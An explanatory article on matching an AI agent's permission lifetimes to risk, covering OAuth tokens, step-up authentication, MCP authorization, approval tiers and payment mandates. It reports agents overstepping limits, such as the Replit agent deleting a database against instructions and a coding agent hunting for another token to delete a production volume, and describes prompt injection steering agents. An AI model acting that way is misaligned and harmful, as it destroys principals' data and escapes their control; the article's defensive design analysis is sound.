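# How long an AI agent's authority should last: matching expiry to risk and task length

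## What an expiry period protects against, and what it costs

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions for someone, such as reading files, sending messages, changing records or paying bills. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. The principal must first give the agent permission to act, which can be open-ended or can end after a set time, called the expiry period, unless somebody renews it. Web services have long set expiry periods for ordinary software. The choice is harder for agents because a single agent may mix harmless actions with irreversible ones, and because its task may take ten minutes or several months.

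"Permission" can mean either a grant or a credential. The grant is the principal's decision to let the agent do something. The credential is the data the agent presents to a computer system to show that it is allowed to do it. The two are related in the same way as a hotel booking and a key card. Hotel staff can recode the card every morning without asking whether the guest still wants the room.

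### Grant and credential

Most of the technical vocabulary comes from OAuth 2.0, the common standard for letting one application use a person's account with another. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the practice OAuth replaced, in which an application that wanted someone's data stored that person's password. The owner could not limit what the application could reach or for how long, and could shut it out only by changing the password, which shut out all the other applications too.

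Under OAuth, the owner approves the application at an authorization server, which then issues an access token, a string that represents specific permissions for a set period. In Hardt's example, a printing service gets a token for a user's photos without receiving her password. A token's permissions are called its scope, and reading a calendar is a different scope from writing to it. The server may also issue a refresh token, which the application exchanges at the authorization server for a new access token when the old one expires. The application never sends the refresh token to the service that holds the data.

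No human takes part in that exchange, so a brand-new access token is no evidence that the principal still wants the work done. Watson (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*, a draft still under discussion at the internet standards body IETF, makes the point explicit: a refresh token neither grants nor renews authorization, and only supplies new access tokens within the bounds of an authorization that already exists. (Hardt uses "authorization grant" for a kind of credential, so anyone who goes on to read the standard will meet the word "grant" in a different sense.)

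### Four durations

Watson gives an example in which a user's grant and the application's refresh token expire at different times. The user authorizes an application for ten days, and the server requires the application to exchange its refresh token at least once every seven. The application does so on day 7, and the new refresh token lasts only three days because no credential may outlive the grant. Had the application waited until day 8, the server would have refused the exchange, even though the grant had two days left.

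On day 7, the access token is seconds old, the last human approval is a week old, and the grant lasts ten days in total. Watson doesn't specify the length of the task, but if the application is arranging a trip that takes a fortnight to settle, the grant will end four days before the work does. These four durations are controlled differently. Software can renew the access token automatically any number of times, but only a person can renew the approval. The principal chooses the length of the grant, sometimes within a maximum that the server imposes. The length of the task depends on the work and may be unknown at the start.

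Confusing a credential's expiry with the expiry of the authority behind it is a serious mistake. A supplier who promises that tokens expire after fifteen minutes has described only the credential, and the agent holding it may be acting on a decision made months ago. Leases, which are grants that end at a set limit unless someone renews them, can have the same problem. If a lease renews automatically without any check, the principal has in effect given a standing permission, whatever the expiry date on the token.

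Agent tasks can last minutes or days. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, a design paper from the network company Cloudflare, argues that a credential should last as long as the task, which for an agent is often minutes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about the AI company's coding agent, mentions a customer, Nuro, whose research agents work overnight and hand over results by morning. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one of the longest documented cases. Jarred Sumner rewrote Bun, a widely used JavaScript toolkit, in another programming language with about 50 Claude Code workflows that he ran continuously over 11 days. He works at Anthropic, which owns Bun. For most of those days he read the outputs and corrected the process, so the task probably seldom went more than a day without a human checking it.

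These are running times, unlike the "time horizons" that the research group METR publishes, which measure how long a task takes a skilled human. An agent may finish a person's week of work in an hour.

Some work has no end. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), another IETF draft, describes a home controller that turns on the lights and the coffee maker every weekday at seven. Matching the credential to the task, as Silverlock recommends, doesn't settle how long this controller's credential should last, because the nearest thing to a task is one morning's routine, and the owner clearly does not want to approve that every morning.

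### What expiry guards against

The classic threat that expiry protects against is theft. Silverlock points out that credentials that stay valid after the work is done remain in memory, logs and configuration settings, where someone can find and replay them. An expired token is useless to whoever finds it, but this protection holds only if every credential within a thief's reach expires. A thief who can use a stolen refresh token can keep collecting new access tokens until the refresh token or the grant behind it ends, however short-lived each access token is. Silverlock also calls for tying each token to a secret key that the model never receives. A copied token is useless without the key, which provides some of the same protection without relying on expiry.

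Expiry protects much less against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows it as an instruction. The request then comes from the legitimate holder of a genuine credential. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes injection as a way around authorization: an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the principal's authority for the particular request it is making. A short-lived token does not help if the misled agent refreshes it. Having fewer permissions active when the planted text arrives does help, because an agent that currently has no permission to make payments cannot pay the attacker.

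A principal may also change their mind about a permission or no longer be around to manage it. The direct remedy is for the principal to revoke the permission. Chen and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to plan a picnic. She should be able to say "cancel the picnic planning" and have every related permission withdrawn while the assistant's other work continues. The existing OAuth mechanism revokes one token at a time, so somebody has to build and maintain a record of which tokens belong to which task. The owner of the automated home, who later sells the house, also has no standard way to withdraw every permission in one step. Expiry is the fallback when nobody remembers to withdraw a permission or nobody is left to do so.

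The forgotten agent is a similar case, except that no one ever decides anything. Another of Chen and colleagues' users, Dana, wants an agent to file notes with a service that has no authorization server. Her only practical option is to copy a fixed key into the agent's settings, and that key is long-lived, all-or-nothing and invisible to her once she has set it up. If she forgets about it, the agent keeps the access that an expiry period would have ended.

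Expiry limits what an agent or a thief can do later, but it doesn't prevent harm done before the limit, and software can do harm quickly. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the account of Jeremy Crane, founder of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. He says a coding agent deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it in a single call to the cloud provider, and a 30-hour outage followed. Notebookcheck also reports that the deletion took nine seconds. Even a ten-minute lease is long enough for more than sixty incidents of that length.

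Sumner ran into a milder version of this problem about two minutes into one run, when several copies of the model sharing the same files began issuing commands that set aside or discard unsaved work, and interfered with each other. He fixed it by telling them never to use those commands. A shorter time limit would not have helped, because the problem was what the agents could do in the first two minutes.

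### Two ways to get it wrong

An expiry period that is too long leaves stale authority, meaning a permission that still works after the reason for giving it has gone. For example, the house may have a new owner, the supplier may have lost the contract, or the employee who wanted the weekly report may have left. The agent keeps working and no one complains, so the harm appears only if a thief uses the permission or a planted instruction gets the agent to misuse it.

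An expiry period that is too short causes problems immediately, because work stops. Watson expects users of background applications to suffer most, such as those of travel or task managers that depend on a calendar or an inbox, because the principal is not at the screen when access runs out. Similarly, an agent working overnight loses seven hours if its permission ends at midnight and the principal wakes at seven.

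Renewal requests take time to answer, and although they are meant to protect the user, they can also give her very little information to decide with. Alice gave her picnic instruction on Monday. On Tuesday afternoon she receives a request to book a park and write to her calendar, with no reminder of what it is for. Chen and colleagues remark that she may be unable to tell it from a phishing attempt. She can refuse and make the task fail, or agree without knowing what she is authorising.

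People who are asked for approval too often stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, the usual term. Anthropic reports that users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most of the prompts are probably for harmless commands that careful readers would accept too. A trial with paid testers provides better evidence. They blocked about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. However, Anthropic published these numbers to argue for replacing the prompts with its own automatic check, and the testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. The trial also tested only prompts within one sitting. Renewals that come days apart may tire people less, so applying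 the 5% figure to them would be a guess.

Anthropic also reports that 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. People who get too many requests make the permission permanent, so a period that was too short becomes far too long. Chen and colleagues warn that developers, too, will request broad, long-lived permissions at the outset if they have no good way to ask for them as the need arises. Their draft calls these permissions "god tokens".

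### One agent, four permissions

Suppose an office manager has an agent fit out a new office over six weeks. The agent reads suppliers' catalogues throughout, edits an order list that the whole team shares, and pays invoices as they come in. At the end, it deletes the company's accounts with its old suppliers.

These actions differ in how much damage they can do and how often the agent needs them. Reading a catalogue changes nothing, and the agent does it every day. A wrong line in the order list is easy to fix if a colleague sees it before someone orders from it, so the harm depends on how long the error goes unnoticed. The agent needs to make payments at irregular intervals, and a payment may be final once the bank has sent it. The deletion happens once, takes moments, and may destroy an order history that nobody can rebuild.

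No single expiry period suits all four permissions. If they all last six weeks, the agent never stalls, but it can pay and delete from the first morning, while it spends its days reading strangers' text that could contain planted instructions. If they last ten minutes, the powers to pay and delete lapse quickly, but the manager has to renew the right to read catalogues all day and is used to clicking "approve" by the time a false invoice turns up among the requests. If they last a day, the catalogue reading still stops every weekend, and the permission to delete lasts thousands of times longer than the deletion.

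The obvious fix is to give each permission its own expiry period. Watson's draft allows this, such as a short-lived token for financial data and a long-lived one for basic user information. But this means more tokens to manage and more requests to the user. When a single refresh token covers several permissions, Watson recommends that the server report the shortest time remaining, but acknowledges that an application may then ask its user to renew access that was not about to expire.

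Separate expiry periods help a great deal with reading, editing and paying, and one can try to calculate each period from the harm that the permission could do before anybody noticed. They suit deletion badly because even a short permission could start weeks too early, and the agent could still delete the wrong accounts while it lasts. The manager needs to see the list of accounts just before the agent deletes them. Step-up authorization serves this purpose by requiring stronger or more recent proof of the principal's consent before a sensitive action.

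## Asking for fresh proof before a dangerous call

*OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023), the internet standard RFC 9470, defines how a service can refuse a call with a valid token because the login behind the token is too old or too weak. It was written for people using websites and applies equally to agents. The authorization server sets how a user must log in without information about what the application will later request, but the service has the details of each request when it arrives. In the standard's example, a shop requires a stronger login for purchases above a threshold that it calculates itself, using a method unavailable to the authorization server.

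The refusal includes two parameters that describe what login would be enough. `max_age` is the maximum number of seconds allowed since the user last responded to a login prompt. `acr_values` lists the acceptable kinds of login in order of preference, using labels that the two servers agree on. One acceptable kind might be a login with a passkey, a secret key that stays on the user's device and that she unlocks with a fingerprint or PIN.

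### One refused deletion

Suppose an engineer connects an agent to her company's hosting service at 13:00 and logs in with a password. Three hours later the agent tries to delete a test environment, a separate running copy of the company's software with its own data. The service allows deletions only if the user has logged in with a passkey in the last five minutes.

1. At 16:00 the agent's software sends the call with its access token. The token is in date and its scope covers deletion. It also contains the time of the engineer's login (`auth_time`, 13:00) and the kind of login (`acr`, a password).
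2. The service calculates that the login is 10,800 seconds old and refuses the call:

```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_user_authentication",
    acr_values="passkey", max_age="300"
```

3. The agent's software opens the authorization server's login page in the engineer's browser and passes on both values.
4. At 16:02 she logs in with her passkey, and the authorization server issues a new access token with the new login time.
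5. At 16:03 the agent's software repeats the call. The login is now a minute old, so the service deletes the environment.

Refreshing the token would not have got the agent past step 2. A new access token issued at 15:59 would still have an `auth_time` of 13:00, because renewal doesn't change that value. The service can therefore use `auth_time` to check how long ago a human last signed in.

If the engineer has no passkey, the authorization server should return an error. If it instead issues another token that the service will reject, the agent's software could keep repeating the same request. Bertocci and Campbell also warn that a malicious service could use the mechanism to trigger login prompts, and that demanding stronger logins from only some users may reveal which accounts are worth attacking. They let the service decide which calls need a fresh login and how recent it must be, although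 payment law sets some of these thresholds for banks.

### More permission is not a fresher login

Many agents reach outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its revision of 28 July 2026, which WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026) describes as current in September, includes a "Step-Up Authorization Flow". Despite its name, the flow deals with missing scope, not the age of a login.

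Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), when an agent that may only read files tries to write one, the server should return a 403 response with the error `insufficient_scope`. That response should name every scope the operation needs, such as `files:write`, so that the user does not face several requests for a single action. The agent's software adds these scopes to those it requested before, asks the user to authorize the combined set, and retries the call a few times at most.

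This solves part of the office manager's problem, since her agent doesn't need permission to delete accounts until it first tries to delete one. But once she agrees, the agent has that permission along with its others, and no step in the flow removes it after the deletion. Bertocci and Campbell describe a tidier arrangement for their own protocol, in which the software keeps the everyday token separate from the stronger, shorter-lived one and picks the right one for each call.

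An agent that already has the deletion scope gets no refusal, however old the login is. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) points out that MCP's list of supported standards omits RFC 9470, and that the authorization text doesn't mention that RFC's error code, `max_age`, `acr_values` or `auth_time`. WorkOS sells login software and has an interest in the gap, but the published list does omit the standard.

A developer can add RFC 9470 to a server anyway, but few MCP clients can handle the server's refusal, according to WorkOS's *Step-up authentication for AI agents* (2026). The others return a generic error to the model, which may then try another way to do the same thing. Support for scope requests has been patchy too. A bug report from February, *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), describes a version of the coding tool Cursor that made users log out completely and start again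 to grant one more permission.

### Reaching a principal who is away

The login in step 4 requires the engineer to be at her browser, so it doesn't suit an agent working overnight. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) specifies a way to reach her on another device, usually a phone. The agent's software contacts the login server directly and identifies her, for example by email address. The server replies at once with a reference number, then sends a prompt to her phone, where she logs in and approves or refuses.

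The software can ask the server repeatedly for the result, wait for a notification and then collect it, or have the server deliver the tokens directly. It can also use the `requested_expiry` parameter to request a time limit for the prompt. This limit is separate from the lifetime of any token that follows. A prompt might stay open for eight hours so that the engineer can answer it in the morning, while the resulting token lasts only five minutes.

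The designers had in mind people standing at a bank counter or a petrol pump. Their request can include a short `binding_message`, such as a code, that appears on both the customer's phone and the screen in front of her, so she can check that they belong to the same transaction. Someone whose agent contacts her at 3 a.m. has no second screen to compare. The message could describe the action instead, but then she is relying on text from the agent's side, and a prompt injection can influence that text if the model writes it.

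*Asynchronous Authorization*, documentation from another login company, Auth0, explains how to combine the phone prompt with Rich Authorization Requests, a standard format for describing exactly what an application wants to do. The phone fetches those details and shows them before the user answers. MCP has not adopted phone approval either. Ayesha (2026) lists it as an open question for the protocol in a developers' conference talk, *Out of Band, Just in time Auth for MCP*.

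### Approving one deletion

The engineer's login at 16:02 satisfies the five-minute rule until 16:07. Until then, the agent can delete a second environment, or the production system that customers use, without prompting her again. If the service applies the same rule to replacing access keys, she may have logged in to do that and not know about any deletion. A recent login shows that she is present, but not that she agrees to this call. If planted text has misled the agent, her genuine login will let the attacker's request through.

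Shortening `max_age` requires a more recent login but doesn't show the user what she is approving. WorkOS's tutorial therefore adds a separate approval for each operation. When the agent first calls `delete_environment`, the service deletes nothing. It records the user, the tool and a hash of the call's arguments (a short fingerprint that changes if the arguments change), then returns a link, which the agent passes to the user. The linked page requires a fresh login and shows the operation and the environment's name above the approve button.

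The agent then repeats the call with the approval's reference number. The service carries it out only if the user, tool and fingerprint all match, the user has approved, and no more than five minutes have passed since the request. In the same database operation, the service marks the approval as used, so two simultaneous calls cannot both use it. An approval for `env_staging_old` cannot be used for any other environment.

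WorkOS's sample code can leave nested fields out of the fingerprint. It passes JavaScript a list of the top-level argument names, and JavaScript drops any nested field whose name is not on that list. This is harmless in the tutorial, where the environment's name is a top-level argument. But if a tool nested that name one level down, the test environment and the production system could produce the same fingerprint, and approval for one would work for the other.

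A passkey can provide stronger evidence of the approval. The server hashes the operation's details together with a random number and sends the result to the user's device as the challenge to sign. After the user unlocks the key, the device signs the challenge, and the server checks the signature against the operation it is about to perform. If anyone has changed the environment's name in the meantime, the check fails. But an ordinary passkey prompt shows the website's name, not the operation, so the user still depends on the web page to show her the details the server hashed.

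The page where a person confirms a dangerous call must be outside the agent's control. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server ask for confirmation inside the chat, but WorkOS objects that the answer comes back through the same software that made the request. A safer MCP option sends the user to a browser page that the agent's software cannot inspect. The server must then check who opened the link, because an attacker could otherwise start a request and trick someone else into completing it. None of these designs ensures that a person will refuse a bad request, and experiments are needed to test whether people do.

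### Sorting actions into tiers

Asking for approval on every call would bring back the approval fatigue that Anthropic reported, so somebody has to decide which calls need approval. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes by what it would take to undo them. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions by impact and reversibility into those the agent performs alone, those it performs while notifying an operator, and those that need approval beforehand. The two schemes fit together roughly as follows.

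| Class (Zhai and colleagues) | What undoing it takes | Example | Likely tier (AWS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Nothing, because nothing changed | Reading a file | Agent acts alone |
| Reversible | An exact inverse | Setting a flag, then unsetting it | Agent acts alone if the impact is low |
| Compensable | A remedy that leaves an acceptable result, at a cost | Cancelling a booked ticket for a fee | Notification or approval, depending on the cost |
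| Irreversible | No remedy, or one that costs too much | A settled payment; deleting the only copy of data | Approval |

AWS's advice on the middle tier is inconsistent. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends a human reviewer even for low-risk changes, and stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Under that advice, the office manager would have to approve every edit to the shared order list. The three-tier version is more practical for an agent that makes dozens of such edits a day.

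The four classes also don't account for data leaks. Zhai and colleagues studied how well an agent adapts when its user changes her mind halfway through a task, so they consider only changes to the outside world. Their scheme counts reading a confidential file as harmless, although it may be the first step in a leak, and fetching a web page can send stolen data out in the address. Their name for the harmless class, "idempotent", can also mislead. Programmers usually call an action idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, which is true of deleting an account even though the deletion does harm.

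The same tool can belong to different classes in different circumstances. A wrong line in the office agent's order list goes from reversible to compensable once a colleague orders from it, because the company may then have to pay to return the goods. Deletion is recoverable while a good backup exists. Zhai and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using simulated tools they had labelled in advance. Over 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, they compared several ways of handling a change of plan. Going back only as far as the first action that conflicted with the new plan scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality and discarded 0.78 completed steps per run, while starting again from scratch scored 3.17 and discarded 11.41. The labels were useful for planning a recovery, but the researchers assumed they were accurate.

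In a real service, either the developers or the organisation deploying the agent assigns the classes. WorkOS has the developer write a list of sensitive tools. AWS advises against leaving the decision to a language model that reads the same untrusted material as the agent, because planted text could make it treat a dangerous call as routine. The decision should instead follow fixed rules based on the action, its target, and signals such as the time of day or an unusual number of requests. A gateway between the agent and its tools can enforce these rules.

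It makes sense to treat any unlisted action as irreversible until someone has reviewed it. A class that is too strict gives the user some needless prompts, but one that is too lenient lets the call run without asking anybody, and nobody notices the mistake until after the damage. WorkOS also notes that a model that is refused may try a neighbouring tool that the developer forgot to protect.

AWS allows a reviewer to approve a routine operation once for all future cases if the approval is limited to a particular command, form of request or resource. For riskier operations, it recommends either forbidding such approvals or having someone reconfirm them at set intervals, which in effect gives them an expiry period.

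### Would a step-up demand have saved the database?

In July 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, with records on more than 1,200 executives. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent did this during a freeze on changes and against explicit instructions to get human approval first. The approval rule was an instruction to the model, so the model could ignore it. If the database itself had required a fresh approval, the agent could not have deleted the data without one.

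The nine-second PocketOS deletion is a harder case, though the public accounts rest largely on what Crane, the founder, wrote afterwards. According to Security Boulevard's *Nobody Asked AI to Delete Anything* (2026), it happened on 24 April 2026, while Cursor was using Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine job in a test environment. When the agent's credential did not match, it searched unrelated files and found another token. Crane had intended this token only for managing web domains, but it gave access to far more. The agent used it to send a command directly to the hosting company Railway, deleting the production volume, the storage that held the live database.

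A step-up demand in Cursor, or in a tool server that PocketOS ran, would probably have made no difference, because the agent went straight to Railway's interface. Railway itself would have had to make the demand for every token that could delete a volume, including fixed tokens like this one, which normally record no login time. It would also have needed a rule, like the one in WorkOS's software, that treats a missing login time as too old. Crane similarly concluded that "the enforcement layer has to live in the integrations themselves," as quoted in ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds*.

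If Railway had had such a rule, the call would have waited for Crane to respond. A bare login request might still not have prevented the deletion, since he could easily have thought it was part of repairing the test environment's credential. An approval page that listed only the volume's identifier would have helped only if he recognised it. He would have had the best chance of catching the mistake if the page had said that the volume held the production database and its backups. Railway would have had to write that description from its own records, because the agent had wrongly assumed that the deletion would affect only the test environment.

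In *5 Lessons from the 9-Second AI Agent That Deleted a Production Database*, Balinov lists keeping the backups on the same storage as the live data among the causes of the incident. A developer who knew only that backups existed might have classed the deletion as recoverable and let the agent proceed alone.

Two simpler measures might have prevented the loss without asking Crane anything. A token restricted to web domains could not have deleted the volume. Railway could also have delayed the deletion. The Coders Blog's *AI Agents* reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed an old interface that lacked the company's usual delay and said Railway had since fixed it. A delay lets the owner cancel the deletion, so nobody has to judge the request correctly within seconds, but somebody must notice it before the delay ends.

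## Payment mandates with several expiry periods: Verifiable Intent and AP2

A step-up demand works only if the principal can answer when the agent reaches the sensitive action, and some purchases can't wait for an answer. A shopper who wants a pair of shoes for less than $100 may be asleep when the price drops, and it may rise again before she wakes. A payment mandate lets her approve the purchase in advance. She signs a record of what the agent may buy and how much it may spend, and the shop and the payment companies later check the purchase against that record.

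Two related designs work this way. Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, specifies the signed records. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, also specifies who shows a mandate to the shopper and who checks it. Mastercard's announcement, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026), describes Verifiable Intent as aligned with AP2 but able to work with other protocols.

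### Four lifetimes in one chain

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a version 0.1 draft, arranges signed credentials in two or three layers. Each layer specifies the key that must sign the next, so a shop can trace a purchase to the shopper and then to the credential provider, the company that supplies her payment details.

There are two modes. In immediate mode, the shopper sees and signs the final cart and price, and the agent only passes them on. In autonomous mode, she signs a set of limits, and the agent chooses a purchase within them.

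| Credential | Who signs it | What it contains | Approximate lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1: identity | Credential provider | Email address, last four card digits, the key of the shopper's device | 1 year |
| Layer 2, immediate mode | Shopper's device | Final cart and payment | 15 minutes |
| Layer 2, autonomous mode | Shopper's device | Limits on the purchase, the agent's key | 24 hours to 30 days |
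| Layer 3, autonomous mode only | Agent | Final cart for the shop, final payment for the card network | 5 minutes |

These figures come from Mastercard's overview of the specification. The overview uses "must" for some rules, such as the one that both parts of an autonomous mandate name the same agent key, but not for any of these figures. The binding format rules are in a separate document, so the overview alone does not require a shop to reject a mandate that lasts 31 days.

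Digital Applied's company blog post *Mastercard Verifiable Intent* gives a maximum of seven days for each credential, which is hard to reconcile with an identity credential that lasts about a year. The post also describes the agent requesting a replacement from the issuer, whereas in Mastercard's design the shopper's own device signs the mandate. Because of these discrepancies, Mastercard's own figures are the better guide.

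The overview doesn't explain the lengths, but they make sense given what each credential can do. The identity credential authorises no purchase by itself, and its contents rarely change. With a one-year expiry, the shopper doesn't have to enrol repeatedly, and a thief who copied the credential would still need the key on her device. Fifteen minutes is ample time to submit a finished cart. An autonomous mandate has to last as long as the wait for the right price or the next delivery. The agent's own signature only has to stay valid while it passes through the payment system.

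The five-minute expiry on the agent's signature mostly stops someone from replaying an old one. As with a short-lived access token, it does little to restrict the agent's authority, because the agent can sign again at any time while the shopper's mandate is in force.

A 30-day autonomous mandate lasts 2,880 times as long as a 15-minute immediate approval. It also specifies less, since the shopper signs it without having seen the final cart. The limits she signs therefore have to replace the review she would give the cart in immediate mode.

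### From signature to payment

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* splits the shopper's permission into two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the shop verifies it. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, the card network and the shop's payment processor. Each mandate is "open" while it contains only limits, and "closed" once the shopper or agent ties it to a particular cart. If the shopper is present, she approves the closed mandates herself; otherwise, she signs the open ones and the agent closes them. Articles about AP2's first version describe Intent, Cart and Payment mandates instead, but that arrangement has changed, according to FARIGATE, a product for verifying agents' payments.

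AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes the scenario "Buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100." The purchase could go as follows, using Verifiable Intent's lifetimes and invented dates and prices.

1. On 1 June, the agent repeats the instruction back to the shopper and drafts two open mandates. One lists the shoe's product ID, a quantity of one and the permitted shop. The other sets a maximum of $99.99. Both contain the agent's public key and expire after 30 days.
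2. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model involved, shows her the contents. She confirms with a fingerprint, and her device signs both mandates.
3. At 3 a.m. on 13 June, the shoes fall to $92. The agent fills a cart, and the shop returns a signed checkout for $98, including $6 for delivery.
4. The agent creates closed mandates that contain a hash of that checkout, and signs them with its own key.
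5. It sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks the signatures and limits and returns a payment token for this purchase.
6. It sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop, which compares them with the cart. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout, and the payment goes through.
7. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

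If the payment system is down for ten minutes after step 4, the agent's signatures lapse and it signs new ones without asking the shopper. If the shoes don't fall below $100 until 5 July, her mandate will have lapsed and the agent must ask her again. She may have bought other shoes by then. But if she bought other shoes on 5 June and forgot to tell the agent, its purchase on 13 June would still pass every check.

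The amount limit applies to the whole payment, but the shopper's instruction was about the price of the shoes. If the shoes fell to $95 and delivery cost $8, the credential provider would refuse the $103 payment even though the shoes were below $100.

The split into two mandates also gives her some privacy. The checkout mandate, which goes to the shop, doesn't have to contain her maximum price, so the shop is less able to price just below it. This depends on the agent not revealing her maximum while it shops, and on the shop's payment processor not sharing the payment mandate with the shop.

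### Limits on time, money and repetition

AP2 has no fixed lifetimes. Its specification recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, much as Silverlock does for ordinary credentials. This is easy to follow for a grocery order but hard for the shoes, because nobody knows when, or whether, the price will fall. In AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the expiry field is optional, and the sample open mandate lasts one hour. The examples in AP2's *Agent Authorization* pair another one-hour mandate with a user credential that lasts a little over six years. These lifetimes are only illustrations, and an hour would be too short for someone waiting for a sale.

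A payment mandate can include several other limits:

- an amount range for each payment
- a list of permitted payees, and another of permitted cards or accounts
- a range of dates on which the payment may take place
- a recurrence rule, which lets the agent reuse the mandate daily, weekly, monthly or on demand, with an optional maximum number of uses
- a total budget across those uses

The date range can limit a mandate that has no expiry by restricting when the money moves. The expiry field sets how long the mandate itself is usable.

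A shorter expiry period reduces the largest possible loss only when another rule limits how quickly the agent can spend. Suppose the office manager lets her agent order on demand from four named suppliers, with limits of $2,000 an order, ten orders and $12,000 in total. Ten orders at the maximum would cost $20,000, so the budget limits the loss to $12,000. The agent could spend all of that in the first hour, however soon the mandate expires after that. If a recurrence rule allowed only one order a week, a 30-day mandate would leave room for five orders, or $10,000 at most, while a 24-hour mandate would leave room for one, or $2,000.

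Her six-week task would outlast a 30-day mandate, so she would have to sign a second one. The renewal involves a real check because her device has to sign it. However, the budget limit applies to each mandate separately, so two agents with $12,000 each could spend $24,000 between them.

Someone has to keep a running count to enforce budgets and recurrence rules, because each payment looks acceptable by itself. Checking either limit in AP2 therefore includes tracking earlier payments. Under the specification, the shopping agent is not to present a single-purchase mandate again unless the first attempt is rejected. The shopping agent is an odd choice for this duty, because it is the only participant expected to run on a language model in AP2 and, according to the specification, it may be an attacker. The credential provider would do better to keep its own record, since it handles every attempt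 to pay.

The documentation is also inconsistent about units. Payment amounts and the amount range are both defined in whole cents, but the example range has a maximum of 100.50. The budget's definition names no unit, and its example is 1000.00. Software that compared this directly with amounts in cents would stop the agent at $10. The opposite mistake is worse, because if a developer writes a budget in cents and the verifier reads it as dollars, the agent can spend a hundred times what the principal approved.

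### Who can call the shopper back

The shop can require the shopper to return and confirm, for instance when her request doesn't name a specific product. In AP2, the shop or the credential provider asks for this by returning the error `unresolved_constraint`, and she can then approve the finished cart herself. A verifier must treat any limit it doesn't recognise as failed, so a new kind of limit may block a legitimate purchase at a shop that doesn't yet support it.

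The card issuer, the credential provider or the shop may challenge a payment through existing systems such as 3-D Secure, in which a cardholder confirms an online payment with her bank. Payment law can also require her to authenticate again, whatever she has already signed.

The shop is a useful check, but it isn't neutral because it profits from the sale. It also risks a chargeback, in which the bank takes the money back after a dispute, so it has good reason to call the shopper back if her authority looks doubtful. It has much less reason to do so if the agent has picked the most expensive permitted item.

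### The wrong purchase within the limits

The agent's freedom depends mostly on how the shopper describes what she wants, and the shoe mandate can leave it very little. A sample mandate in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* permits only one item, a women's size 9 sneaker, from one shop. Extra items in the cart fail the check, so the agent could not add a second pair or a warranty.

In Mastercard's looser example of an autonomous purchase, the agent may buy a racket and some balls for under $300 from one named shop. Verifiable Intent enforces limits on amount, payee and merchant, but treats product name, brand, colour and size as background information. The agent could buy a child's racket for $290 and satisfy the enforced limits, unless the shopper had also signed a list of permitted products.

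Prompt injection could exploit that room. The agent has to read product pages, where a shop or a reviewer can plant text that steers it towards a worse or more expensive item. If the item is within the limits, the signatures are genuine and every check passes. Mandates still help a great deal against an instruction to send $5,000 to a stranger, because the credential provider checks the payee and the amount with ordinary code, which planted text can't affect.

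An attacker could also mislead the agent before the shopper signs. The agent drafts the mandate, and the trusted surface displays the draft. AP2 gives each permitted item an ID and a title, but the shop matches only the ID. If a misled agent paired the title of the right shoes with the ID of another product, the shopper could approve one item and receive the other. A trusted surface could prevent this by looking up the ID rather than relying on the agent's title. Some versions of AP2's design make the company that supplies the agent responsible for that surface and for the signing key, so the shop has to trust the company to keep both out of the agent's reach.

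AP2 defines only two kinds of limit on the cart, permitted shops and permitted items. Neither covers the delivery address or the right to return goods. The sample cart for the sneakers includes a 30-day return policy, but the sample mandate doesn't require one, so an agent could buy the right shoes at the right price in a sale with no returns. This increases the risk because buyers often rely on a return policy to undo a bad purchase. Developers can define further limits, and a delivery address and a minimum return period would be sensible first additions.

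According to PPC Land's *Mastercard and Google's new trust layer could reshape how AI buys*, the signed record is most clearly useful in settling disputes when the agent acts alone, for example if it books a flight over budget or buys the wrong version of a product. The record would help the shopper in the first case, since it shows that the agent broke a limit, but it could hurt her in the second. If she signed for any racket under $300 and the agent bought a child's racket, the record is good evidence that she authorised the purchase. Both specifications leave the handling of disputes to others.

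A purchase can also become wrong because circumstances have changed since the mandate was signed. *Verifiable Intent* (Borthwick and Msebenzi, 2026), an independent draft submitted to the IETF, gives the example of an agent with a valid mandate to buy shares on an exchange that has halted trading. The draft proposes limits that depend on outside conditions, such as whether a market is open or a wallet has enough money. Just before the purchase, the verifier would fetch a signed statement from an outside observer, no older than the mandate allows. If the check failed, the purchase would stop.

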